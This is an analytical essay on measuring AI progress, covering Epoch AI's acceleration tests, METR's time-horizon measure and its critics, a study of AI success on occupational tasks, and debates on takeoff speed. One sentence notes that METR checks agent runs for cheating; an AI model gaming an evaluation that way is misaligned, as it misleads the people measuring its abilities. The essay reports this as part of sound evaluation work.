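Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure: a single straight line, two joined lines, two separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and five curves that bend upwards. The steepest was a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a finite date. To compare the curves, Epoch AI fitted each one to the data up to some point, used it to predict the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated. This is a fairer test than closeness of fit, because a curve with many bends can follow past data well and still predict badly.

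On three of the measures, the two separate lines predicted best overall. Reasoning models jumped once and then improved two to three times as fast. But on any single measure, several of the upward-bending curves predicted about as well. So the data don't show whether the pace changed once or has been rising all along, and the two possibilities lead to very different forecasts.

WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best. Epoch AI suggests that this is because a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools, and companies haven't focused on training models for those conditions. The WeirdML data also covers only about a year before reasoning models, so a change could have gone unnoticed.

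Progress on WeirdML was fast even though it didn't accelerate. *WeirdML Time Horizons* converts the scores into the length of tasks that models can handle, using a language model's estimates of how long each task would take a person. By that measure, the length doubled about every 4.8 months, from 24 minutes for GPT-4 in June 2023 to 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. This is a good example of the steady progress that gradualists describe, with no sign of a break, yet the length grew more than 90-fold in under three years.

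Epoch AI warns that the three measures that show faster progress are concentrated in programming and mathematics. In both fields a computer can check whether an answer is right, so companies can use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts huge numbers of problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This training is harder to apply where answers can't be scored automatically, so progress in writing or strategic judgement may not have sped up in the same way. The three measures also overlap, since FrontierMath contributes to both the ECI and the mathematics index. Together they are good evidence of an acceleration in the skills companies have targeted, but much weaker evidence of one in other skills.

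### How METR builds the time horizon

METR first measures how long tasks take people. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They have about five years of relevant experience on average and generally receive the same instructions and tools as the AI. For each task, METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which gives one very slow worker less influence than an ordinary average would. If one person finishes in one hour and another in four, the task counts as a two-hour task (the square root of 1 × 4).

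METR then gives each task to an AI agent six times and checks suspicious runs for cheating. Finally it fits an S-curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time:

chance of success = 1/(1 + e^(−*k*(ln *H* − ln *t*)))

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *k* is the steepness of the curve and *H* is the model's time horizon. When *t* equals *H*, the model has a 50% chance of success. With a *k* of 1, a model with a two-hour horizon would succeed at 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour ones.

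The time horizon measures the difficulty of the task, though its name leads many people to think it is how long a model can work by itself. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

### From seven months to 3.6

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., March 2025) introduced the measure and found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. GPT-2 could complete tasks that take a person a couple of seconds, GPT-4 about five minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model when the paper came out, nearly an hour. The paper also reported signs that the doubling time had fallen to about four months in 2024. Epoch AI's search for a break in METR's data found a 40% speed-up in October 2024, just after the first reasoning models appeared.

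METR (2026) published new estimates in January from a larger collection of tasks. The doubling time was still 196 days over the whole period since 2019, which METR rounds to seven months, but about 4.3 months for models since 2023 alone. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), METR's update of 20 November, puts it at about 3.6 months. The shorter doubling times come from looking at more recent models, not from correcting a mistake in METR's earlier figure. The long-run average hardly moved when METR changed the tasks.

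A doubling every seven months multiplies the time horizon by 3.3 in a year. At 4.3 months the factor is about 7, and at 3.6 months it is about 10. On a chart with a logarithmic axis, the line gets roughly twice as steep, and a reader could easily mistake this for a continuation of the earlier trend.

Estimates of individual models' time horizons are much less certain than the trend. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. In March, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that this was far too low, because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. But the 95% interval for that figure ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few very long tasks and the model could do most of them.

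Kinniment and colleagues estimated that by November the best public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. That is close to the forecast Cotra had given up on. It would also mean only a little over one doubling since February, which doesn't fit a doubling time of 3.6 months. The most likely reason is that the two estimates come from different tasks and the February one was very rough, so comparing them is a poor way to judge the pace in 2026.

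### The measure's limits and its critics

METR acknowledges that its figures have limits. The people it times have no prior experience with the project, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, and somebody familiar with the project might need much less time. The tasks are also tidier than most real work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. In a test described in METR's *Notes*, software project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written fixes that had passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified. METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields, but expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

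Most of these limits affect the level of the time horizon more than its growth. If every figure were ten times too high, the doubling time would stay the same. Saturation can distort the growth rate, however, because it affects the newest models most. In May 2026 METR began warning that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks, and it responded with harder tasks in the November update.

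That update also included tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models were asked to design new AI evaluations, and that METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Kinniment and colleagues found improvement on hard-to-score tasks too, but there is no doubling time for those tasks to compare with the 3.6 months.

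The most serious statistical criticism concerns using the time a task takes humans to measure how hard it is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Difficulty for AI hardly increased between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

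This makes it risky to treat equal multiples as equal progress, but it doesn't account for the acceleration. The best models crossed most of the flat range between March 2023, when GPT-4's horizon was about 5 minutes, and October 2024, when a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 30 minutes. If Fithian is right, horizons should have grown quickly during that time, but they doubled only about every eight months. The faster doublings came later, on tasks where each doubling was harder to achieve, so correcting for the flat range would make the acceleration look larger.

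*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examines uncertainty in the human completion times. METR treats these times as exact and ignores failed attempts. Counting failed attempts raises the time horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. One untested possibility is that METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people. If so, those tasks would take a typical professional longer than the recorded times, and the true growth would be faster than METR reports.

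In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) makes the strongest case that the trend doesn't carry over to real work. He compares time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with internal data from OpenAI and Google on what their employees use AI for. At a success rate of 80%, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

If the gap stayed at a factor of 33, real work would follow the same curve about five doublings later, or a year and a half at the current pace. But Naam found that the gap grew, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolation did. This evidence covers only four months at one company, and the comparison is with extrapolated figures, not time horizons that METR measured. If the gap keeps growing, though, progress on well-defined tasks will be a poor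 guide to progress in ordinary research work.

### How soon an index could show an acceleration

To test this, Ho and colleagues simulated a world in which the pace of progress suddenly doubles, generated the benchmark scores that would result, and gave their method only those scores. With moderate noise, the method detected the change within two to three months if progress sped up for all models. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half the normal level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long, while the size of the acceleration made surprisingly little difference.

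Ho and colleagues also ran simulations with no acceleration. The method still raised an alarm in 38% of cases on average, and in 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the period. At the average rate, an alarm would raise a 10% estimate that progress had just accelerated to only about 23%, even if the method never missed a real acceleration. They recommend using the method as a prompt for further investigation.

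The method can also miss a real acceleration. It detects one only if the later slope is at least twice the earlier one. In the real data the ratio was 1.95, so the method would have missed the 2024 acceleration.

Epoch AI's forecast interval suggests that two to three months is optimistic. If the pace had doubled from 14 to 28 points a year, the frontier would be 3.5 points above the trend after three months. The upper edge of the interval is about 5 points above the trend at the start of the forecast and 6 points above it by November 2026, so a typical record-setting model would need around five months to pass it. An index also covers only models that somebody has tested. METR takes at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model, skips some releases and says its list is not a complete record of the most capable models.

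In practice it took much longer. In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues described a possible speed-up during 2024, and Ho and colleagues did not date the break to April 2024 until late 2025.

An annual report would usually take even longer to show a change. If the pace doubled in January 2026, the main chart in the April 2026 AI Index would not show it, because that chart ends with 2025. The 2027 edition would add one high point, which could be a one-off jump, the start of a steeper trend or luck. Readers would need the 2028 edition, more than two years after the change, to see whether the next year's gain was just as large. Some of the eleven benchmarks would probably be saturated by then. A steady annual chart is therefore weak evidence that no acceleration has begun in the past year or two.

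### Were reasoning models a breakthrough?

Reasoning models are the best recent test of the gradualist argument because progress can be compared before and after their arrival. According to Epoch AI, they brought both a jump in capabilities and a change in the rate of progress.

The 4.7-point jump between the two lines in September 2024 equals about nine months of progress at the earlier rate. Measured against the previous record instead of the trend, o1-mini's lead was 6.6 points, or about a year of progress, with a margin of error from 3 to 8 points. Either figure is small for a discontinuity, and people who fear a sudden breakthrough usually have something much larger in mind.

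The change of slope had a greater effect than the jump. It added almost 8 points a year to the old trend, so by the spring of 2025 it had contributed as much as the jump. By June 2026 the newer line stood at 162 points, while the old line would have reached about 144, a level the frontier had passed in March 2025. The jump accounts for fewer than 5 of the 18 points between the two lines, and the steeper slope accounts for the rest.

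The cause of the change is harder to identify. Epoch AI notes that, within the same few months, companies used much more reinforcement learning and more computation per answer, and trained models to write out their reasoning. The term "reasoning models" covers all of these changes, and the scores can't show how much each one contributed.

A gradualist can fairly reply that there was no explosive growth. The new trend was close to a straight line for 21 months, and it advanced through ordinary product releases. Ho and colleagues also found that a forecast made in September 2024 from the data up to then would have only slightly underestimated progress over the following year. But their forecast used a steeper earlier trend than the 6 points a year in Epoch AI's later analysis, and the error from a wrong slope grows over time. Anyone who plotted the scores in March 2024 would also have seen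 barely any change over the previous year, and would have had better grounds to predict a stall than a doubling of the pace.

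## Whether ability rises across all tasks or jumps on some

A rising index doesn't show whether the gains came from every task or only a few. The most direct test is in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), for which Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues at the research group MIT FutureTech asked experienced workers to rate AI answers to thousands of tasks from their own occupations. The paper's "rising tide" resembles Hornigold's, but has a measurable meaning.

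They look at how a model's success rate changes with the length of a task, in human working time. If the curve is steep, the model nearly always succeeds at tasks below a certain length and nearly always fails above it. A better model moves that drop towards longer tasks, and the tasks in between go from almost certain failure to almost certain success. Mertens and colleagues call this a crashing wave. In a rising tide the curve is nearly flat. Success is only a little lower on long tasks than on short ones, and a better model lifts the whole curve. Most real cases will fall somewhere between the two, and the slope *β* shows where:

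log-odds of success = *α* + *β* × log₁₀(task length)

Here *α* sets the height of the curve, and *β* is the change in log-odds when a task becomes ten times as long.

### Sixty thousand ratings

The tasks come from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what people do in each occupation. Of the 18,786 tasks, GPT-4 selected 11,768 on which it estimated that AI could save at least 10% of the working time. GPT-5 then wrote concrete examples of up to about 150 words each, with all the information needed. One example is to prepare three restaurant bills for a party of five, with happy-hour discounts and separate taxes on food and alcohol, which takes a person about five minutes. Another is to design a nine-month leadership programme at a manufacturer with 1,200 employees, which takes about a week of work.

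The results cover 12,078 examples of 6,648 tasks. Mertens and colleagues used 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025, and five models answered each example in up to 700 words. Workers with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated the answers from 1 to 9 without being told that AI had written them. A 7 means that a manager would accept the answer without edits as just good enough, an 8 means that it matches an average worker's, and a 9 means that it is better. The main results count 7 or above as success, so an answer that saves three hours but needs one correction counts as a failure. The researchers discarded and replaced about 43% of the data they first collected, because of failed attention checks and similar problems, and ended up with 60,845 ratings.

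Models succeeded 60% of the time. They reached the level of an average worker in 49.7% of cases and exceeded it in 27%. A tenfold increase in task length lowers a success rate of 60% to about 53% (a slope of −0.27). In half of the 22 groups of occupations, including healthcare and legal work, length had no statistically significant effect.

The curve for models released in 2025 was higher than the one for 2023 and 2024 but almost parallel to it (the slopes were −0.28 and −0.27), so newer models had improved about equally on short and long tasks. But larger models beat smaller ones mainly on short tasks (the slopes were −0.32 and −0.23). Mertens and colleagues suggest that long tasks may require extra training in combining the parts, which size alone doesn't provide.

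Among frontier models, success on tasks that take an hour and a half rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Across all lengths from five minutes to 24 hours, success rose by between 7.9 and 10 percentage points a year. The first reasoning models came out in the middle of this period and produced a visible jump in the Epoch Capabilities Index, but on these tasks the separate estimates for each quarter roughly fit a steady trend. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a small jump. They are still good evidence for gradual progress, because the tasks cover a much wider range of work than the coding and mathematics tests that dominate the indices.

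### A much steeper curve on METR's tasks

Mertens and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to METR's data, which are mostly on software tasks, and got a slope of −1.08. If the success rate is 50% at one task length, then at ten times that length it falls to about 43% on the curve for their own data and 25% on the curve for METR's.

For any single model, the contrast is probably greater. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average slope of roughly 0.6 in log-odds for each doubling of task length. A tenfold increase is 3.32 doublings, or about −2.0 on the scale used here, which would lower success from 50% to 12%. The slope of −1.08 is probably gentler because it combines weak and strong models, whose success rates drop steeply at different task lengths. But Mertens and colleagues checked for this effect in their own data and found that the curves for single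 models were mostly no steeper than the combined one.

### How task length can double every 2.7 months while success rises slowly

In the same study, the length of task that frontier models could handle at a fixed success rate doubled every 2.7 months, which sounds like the opposite of gradual progress. METR's latest estimate of the doubling time is longer, at 3.6 months.

The flat curve explains this. Doubling the length of a task adds log₁₀ 2 = 0.301 to its logarithm, which lowers the log-odds of success by only 0.27 × 0.301 = 0.081. A model whose log-odds improve by 0.081 can do tasks twice as long as before with the same success rate, but its success rate on tasks of the original length rises only from 50% to 52%.

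Frontier models gained 0.411 in log-odds a year. The table shows how long a doubling takes at that rate on curves of different steepness.

| Tasks and models | Slope per tenfold increase | Success on a task ten times as long, starting from 50% | Log-odds needed for a doubling | Time to gain that much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work tasks, all models | −0.27 | 43% | 0.081 | 2.4 months |
| Work tasks, frontier models | −0.308 | 42% | 0.093 | 2.7 months |
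| METR's tasks, as Mertens and colleagues estimate | −1.08 | 25% | 0.325 | 9.5 months |
| METR's tasks, average for a single model | about −2.0 | 12% | 0.60 | 17.5 months |

The published figure of 2.7 months is in the second row because the researchers estimated it from frontier models, whose curve is slightly steeper. At the same yearly rate of improvement, a doubling would take more than six times as long on METR's typical curve.

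In the same data, the task length at a fixed success rate grew about 22-fold over a full year, while the success rate at a fixed task length rose by about 10 percentage points. Mertens and colleagues prefer the second measure. They point out that if success barely fell as tasks got longer, the doubling time for task length would be extremely short even if models had barely improved.

A flat curve also makes the time horizon depend heavily on the chosen success rate. Extending the fitted line for frontier models to a 50% success rate gives a horizon of about 1,300 hours in August 2025, far longer than nearly all the tasks in the study. At 80%, the horizon never exceeded about five minutes. METR excludes a benchmark from its main analysis if most models have a slope below 0.25 per doubling, because task length then predicts success too poorly for a time horizon to mean much. The slope here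 is 0.08. Fithian, who cites the study as a case of low predictive power, distrusts large jumps in time horizon for the same reason. If length hardly affects success, two models with very different horizons may perform almost equally well on every task. The 2.7-month figure therefore shouldn't go on a chart next to METR's figures.

Which measure matters also depends on what people want from the model. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares two software engineers who use AI. One checks the code every few hours and wants it to be right more often, so better models stop helping once the code is right 100% of the time. The other wants to hand over longer and longer tasks at a tolerable error rate, and there is no limit to how much better models can help with that. On a flat curve, the same models would seem to the first engineer to be improving slowly and to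 the second to be making spectacular progress.

Success rates allow a fairer comparison with METR, whose time horizon doubled about every four months from 2024. Each doubling adds 0.6 to the log-odds of success, so three doublings add 1.8 in a year. That would raise success on METR's tasks from 50% to 86%, compared with about 60% for the work tasks. With the gentler slope of −1.08, METR's tasks would reach about 73%. Going from 10% to 90% requires a gain of 4.4, which would take about two and a half years at METR's rate and almost eleven at the rate Mertens and colleagues found.

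So even the crashing wave takes more than two years to pass over tasks of a given length. MIT FutureTech's announcement of the study, *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026), also describes METR's models as going from almost never succeeding to almost always succeeding "in just a few years". Progress at that speed can disrupt career plans without being a discontinuity.

A steep curve doesn't by itself make progress fast. At a success rate of 50%, a gain of 0.41 in log-odds adds 10 percentage points whether the curve is steep or flat. On a flat curve, nearly all other tasks gain about as much at the same time, while on a steep one only tasks of similar length do. A flat curve could rise suddenly if one new model were far better at everything. The yearly gain, not the slope, is the evidence that the flat curve rose gradually between 2024 and 2025.

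### Why the two curves differ

When Mertens and colleagues left out METR's shortest tasks, some of which take a person only a few seconds and have no counterpart in O*NET, the slope only changed from −1.08 to −0.99. A commenter on the forum post *how to game the metr plot* tried something similar and also found almost no change. Fithian found that METR's tasks hardly get harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes, but that doesn't do much to explain the difference from O*NET either, because most of the O*NET tasks took people between one and ten hours.

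Errors in task length could flatten the curve, since a short task mislabelled as long makes long tasks look easier. METR times people at work where it can, whereas the workers in this study estimated how long each task would take. Mertens and colleagues simulated the effect by adding random errors to the lengths. To flatten a true slope of −1.08 to −0.27, the typical estimate had to be wrong by a factor of 5.5, which they consider implausible. Smaller errors could still account for part of the gap. The simulation also leaves out systematic errors. For example, a worker who says a leadership programme takes a week may be counting all the meetings and drafts involved, while the model only had to describe the programme in 700 words.

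Mertens and colleagues think the nature of the tasks may matter more. In their theoretical model, the slope is steep if longer tasks contain many more steps that depend on one another. One wrong line can stop a program from working, but a manager may accept a project plan with one weak paragraph. The arithmetic of the fifty-step task applies here too, except that many steps in office work don't have to be perfect.

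The steepness of the curve probably depends less on the subject of the work than on its form. Computer and mathematical occupations have a slope of only −0.29 in the study. If software as a subject made the curve steep, they should stand out. One of their tasks is to plan a training session on a new login system for 25 staff. This task involves computers, but the answer doesn't have to be run to check whether it works.

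Evidence from other settings fits this explanation fairly well. *InteractiveWorld* (2026) tested eight models on 120 interactive tasks in six families and measured each task's length by the number of actions in a reference solution. Success fell by 43 percentage points from the shortest tasks in a family to the longest. The longer tasks may also require more searching or have stricter safety rules, so length may not be the cause. By contrast, METR found that the length of a video had little effect on how well models answered questions about it, probably because a question about an hour-long video doesn't need many more steps than one about a short clip.

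Anthropic (2026) measures real use in a million conversations from its Claude app and a million requests that mostly came from businesses' own software. In the business data, success fell from around 60% on tasks of less than an hour to about 45% on tasks of more than five hours. If the typical lengths in those two groups differ about tenfold, the slope is roughly −0.6, between the two curves above. In the app, where users can correct Claude as they go, success fell much more slowly. But Claude judged whether it had succeeded and estimated how long a person would have needed. Anthropic also warns that users choose which tasks to bring. If they avoid long tasks they expect to fail, the curve will look flatter than it would on a fixed set of tasks.

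### What the study left out

Every prompt had to contain all the necessary information, so Mertens and colleagues left out tasks that depend on opening files, using software or going back and forth with other people. This can't fully explain the flat curve, since METR's tasks are self-contained too, as METR (2026) acknowledges. But METR's agents can run commands and test their work over many steps, while the models in the Mertens study wrote a single reply.

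The 700-word limit is less of a problem than the selection of tasks. About 84% of the answers had fewer than 600 words, and if the limit hurt long tasks most, it would have made the curve steeper. But the researchers instructed GPT-5 to write tasks that somebody could answer well in three pages, so the study could include a week-long job that ends in a three-page plan but not one that ends in a working product or a hundred-page audit. The long tasks in the study may therefore be unusually easy for a language model. GPT-4 had also removed more than a third of all O*NET tasks as unsuitable before the study began, which had a similar effect on the overall success rate.

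The ratings may also be too generous on long tasks, an objection the blog post *Rising Tides* raises to the first version of the study. A rater can check in a minute whether a restaurant bill adds up, and one of the rejected answers charged for the calamari incorrectly. Checking whether a hotel's weekend rota keeps to its limit on working hours takes much longer. The rater in that example caught an answer that claimed to meet the limit without showing the hours, though less careful raters might not. But human grading doesn't always favour the models. METR reports that its agents' performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. The results may differ because METR's graders were judging software, whose faults are easier to demonstrate than those of a plan.

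For about a fifth of the ratings, the survey also failed to show the five models' answers in random order. The slope was −0.36 for those ratings and −0.24 for the rest, so this flaw made the curve look slightly too steep.

None of these problems is likely to turn a slope of −0.27 into one of −2.0, and several would affect old and new models alike, so the evidence for parallel improvement is stronger than the evidence for a flat curve. That improvement is still an average over thousands of different tasks. Each example got one answer from each of five models, so the data can't show how any particular task went from failure to success. The average could hide abrupt switches on individual tasks, as in the example of the twenty tests, and people who do one particular job could see a sudden change even if ability rises gradually across the economy. Something like these switches may happen on METR's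 tasks. Fithian found that when a model attempted the same task several times, it either always succeeded or always failed in 83% of cases, while METR's fitted curve implies only about 60%.

### The projection to 2030

If the trend continues, Mertens and colleagues expect that by 2030 frontier models will produce minimally sufficient answers to most of these tasks 88% to 97% of the time, and answers better than an average worker's 78% to 91% of the time. The larger sample has not changed the projection much. The first version, published in April 2026, covered just over 3,000 tasks, and ZDNET's *New MIT jobs report* (2026) quotes its projection of 80% to 95% by 2029. These forecasts are about what models will be able to do when given all the information, and employers may be much slower to use the models.

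The projection adds 0.411 to the log-odds of success every year from 2024 to 2030. The frontier data behind that number cover six quarters and end with GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, so they include none of the models behind the faster progress that METR and Epoch AI reported in November 2026. Mertens and colleagues call their estimates an upper bound, because computing power may become too expensive to keep growing at the same pace and algorithms may improve more slowly. That is reasonable if progress can slow down but not speed up. If the yearly gain doubled from 2027, success on a task that started at 50% in mid-2024 would reach about 98% by mid-2030 instead of 92%. The study can't show whether a slowdown or a speedup is more likely, because its projection assumes a constant rate of progress.

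## Why smooth progress can still be fast

People use "sudden" to mean several different things, and a smooth curve of past progress is evidence against only some of them. The gradualist argument works only if past gradual progress rules out a sudden breakthrough in every sense.

### Four questions about suddenness

Someone who asks whether AI progress will be sudden may be asking any of these:

1. Will there be a discontinuity, or jump, in the curve?
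2. How fast will it rise? A curve without jumps can still climb steeply enough to transform an economy in a few years.
3. Will one project pull far ahead of the others?
4. Will people be surprised?

Sudden jumps, surprise, long leads over rivals and faster progress often don't occur together. Chess ratings climbed for forty years with no great jump, but Kasparov's defeat still came as a shock. The first nuclear weapons were a huge jump in explosive power and gave the United States a four-year lead over the Soviet Union, but physicists had discussed the possibility since the discovery of fission in 1938. OpenAI's first reasoning models brought a jump equal to only about nine months of ordinary progress, and rivals had their own within months. Yet frontier capabilities then improved more than twice as fast as before.

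A long run of smooth data is evidence against a sudden jump, and it gives some indication of how fast progress will be if the rate holds. It is little help in predicting who will lead, because a frontier line shows only the best result at each date and leaves out whoever is in second place. Whether progress surprises people depends partly on whether they were following the data.

### A smooth curve that runs away

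Suppose that *x* is some measure of capability and that it grows according to

*x*′ = 0.1*x*²

where *x*′ is the growth per year. In ordinary exponential growth (*x*′ = 0.1*x*), the percentage growth stays the same. Here it rises in proportion to *x*, so when *x* has doubled, it is growing twice as fast in percentage terms. Dividing both sides by *x*² and integrating from a start of *x* = 1 gives 1 − 1/*x* = 0.1*t*, or

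*x* = 1/(1 − 0.1*t*)

| Year | *x* if *x*′ = 0.1*x*² | *x* if *x*′ = 0.1*x* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.22 |
| 3 | 1.43 | 1.35 |
| 5 | 2 | 1.65 |
| 7.5 | 4 | 2.12 |
| 8.75 | 8 | 2.40 |
| 9.9 | 100 | 2.69 |

The first doubling takes five years, the second two and a half, and the third one and a quarter. Every later doubling happens before year 10, without a jump at any point. After two years the two columns differ by just over 2%, which is less than the margin of error on many benchmarks, so a report card published then would show ordinary growth.

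A gradualist could fairly answer that anyone who looks at growth rates instead of levels can see the warning. Growth in the first five years is 11%, 12.5%, 14%, 17% and 20%. With measurements this clean, nobody should mistake the curve for an exponential by year 5. Real measurements are much noisier, which is partly why Epoch AI couldn't tell a single change of pace from a continuing acceleration.

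Nothing real grows to infinity, so the formula has to fail at some point, but past growth doesn't show whether that happens at *x* = 3 or at *x* = 3,000. It also matters whether any real process follows such a law. The usual candidate is Good's loop, in which machines design better machines.

### Hanson, Yudkowsky and Bostrom

In late 2008, Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), debated takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability, on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky thought that a single project could go from a modest system to one that outclassed the rest of the world in weeks or even hours, since an AI that could improve its own design would use each improvement to find the next. He considered a gradual takeoff unlikely because self-improvement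 should either stall or accelerate sharply, with only a narrow range of diminishing returns leading to anything in between.

Hanson replied that useful ability consists mostly of many separate innovations and pieces of knowledge. Firms copy, buy and sell these, so a leader seldom gets very far ahead, and he saw no reason for AI to be an exception.

Also in 2008, Hanson suggested that if AI brought a transition comparable to the arrival of farming or industry, the world economy might double in between a week and a month. Both men took extremely fast growth seriously and disagreed mainly about whether one project would get far ahead of all the others.

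In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky recast his side as a question about returns on investment, asking how much more thought a mind gets back if it puts a certain amount of thought into improving minds. One of his examples is human evolution, in which our ancestors' brains grew over several million years to three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's. As far as anyone knows, this growth was gradual, but the difference between what humans and chimpanzees can build is enormous. If AI is similar, a smooth rise in some underlying quantity could have very abrupt effects.

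Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, sorted takeoffs by how long they last in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, summarises his categories as fast (minutes to days), moderate (months or years) and slow (decades or centuries). Bostrom connected speed with who leads. If takeoff lasts a few days, a project that is a month ahead may finish before its nearest rival starts, but a month's lead means little if takeoff lasts thirty years.

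These categories are hard to apply because they depend on when one starts and stops measuring. AI Impacts notes that the criteria for whether takeoff has occurred are generally ambiguous.

### Christiano's doubling test

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, proposed a measurable definition of slow takeoff. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Similarly, he expected an eight-year doubling before a two-year one.

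In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Christiano mainly argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to work out than the thing itself, so somebody will build slightly worse AI before incredibly powerful AI, and the slightly worse AI will still be enough to transform the economy. He guessed that AI capable of raising world growth to 50% a year would come years, rather than months or decades, before AI capable of raising it to 100%. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, a shorter statement of the same view, he says the disagreement is about what happens before powerful general AI arrives. He expects weaker systems to have changed the world radically by then.

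He also answered the comparison with chimpanzees. Evolution selected our ancestors for having surviving offspring, and nothing selected chimpanzees for engineering ability. AI companies do select for useful skills, so they should find and sell those skills while they are still half-developed. This seems right for skills that customers pay for, but it is less convincing for an ability that nobody tests or that is worth little until it is nearly complete.

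Christiano's "slow" takeoff would be fast by ordinary standards. World output would double in four years, then grow even faster. Doubling in four years means growing by 19% a year (2^(1/4) = 1.19), whereas the world economy usually grows by about 3% a year and takes 23 years to double at that rate. On Bostrom's scale, Christiano's takeoff would probably count as moderate.

The curve in the table above also passes the test for a slow takeoff. It takes four years to double from 1.25 to 2.5, between years 2 and 6, and its first one-year doubling, from 5 to 10, begins later, in year 8. The formula reaches infinity one year after that doubling ends.

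AI Impacts looked for precedents in estimates of past world output and found that output has nearly always doubled over some period before doubling in a quarter of that time. The exceptions are in the very distant past, probably including one between 10,000 BC and 4,000 BC. This somewhat supports Christiano's expectation, though estimates of Stone Age output are unreliable.

A takeoff can also count as fast under this test when the technology has improved quite steadily. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* illustrates this by dividing the economy into a part that AI drives and everything else. Suppose AI accounts for 1 unit of output and quadruples every year, while the other 100 units grow by 3% a year. Total output goes from 101 to 107, 122, 173 and 369 over four years. The first one-year doubling begins just before the end of the third year, and output grew by only about two-thirds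 in the four years before that. By Christiano's test this is a fast takeoff, even though the AI part grew at a constant rate.

Later work in Christiano's tradition has mostly dropped the word "slow". Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* discusses a model by Tom Davidson, who predicted that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. He expected significantly superhuman AI within another year. The post compares this progress to the slope of Mount Everest, which is steep even though each point is only slightly higher than the one next to it.

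### The exchanges of 2021

In November 2021 MIRI published a series of written conversations in which Yudkowsky went through *Takeoff speeds* and Christiano replied. They began with the wording of Christiano's claim that a slower takeoff means AI has a larger impact sooner. Yudkowsky found this disingenuous, because people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect large effects later, counting from 2021. The effects they expect come sooner only if one counts backwards from when superintelligence becomes possible, and the two sides disagree on when that is.

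Christiano argued that progress rarely jumps in crowded fields, because the many people working hard to improve something valuable have already taken the easy gains, and the rest come in small steps. Yudkowsky answered that people can find a smooth curve behind almost any event afterwards, but that it is much harder to say in advance which curve matters. He also doubted that the economy would double in four years before the most dangerous systems arrived, partly because regulation would keep AI out of much of the economy.

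Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding bets that would separate their views, but they did give probabilities for one event. Christiano gave about an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. A Google system reached the gold-medal standard in 2025. Yudkowsky had given this result at least twice the probability, so someone who started with even odds between their views should have moved to about two to one in his favour, which is a small shift. Both had thought the event improbable, and it is better evidence about how hard mathematics is for AI than about takeoff.

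Christiano's claim about crowded fields can be checked against history, at least roughly.

### Jumps in past technologies

AI Impacts studied how often technologies have made sudden jumps. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that the project examined 37 technological trends, including the size of ships and the power of explosives. For each record, the researchers extended the earlier trend and estimated how many years it would have taken to reach that level. They found ten events that clearly contributed more than a century of progress at once, and another five that clearly contributed between ten and a hundred years. The project's page on the survey (AI Impacts, 2015), last updated in 2021, gives a total of 53 events that were smaller or less certain than the top ten.

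Sending a short message across the Atlantic is one of the best examples of a sudden jump in progress. For centuries, a message could cross only as fast as a ship. According to *AI Impacts*, a collection of results, the first telegraph cable, in 1858, was a jump equal to 2,085 years of progress at the earlier rate, and the second, in 1866, was a jump of 1,335 years. The 1858 cable failed after a few weeks, so most people saw little change until 1866. Grace (2015) estimates that nuclear weapons were an even larger jump, equal to about 6,000 years of earlier progress in explosives.

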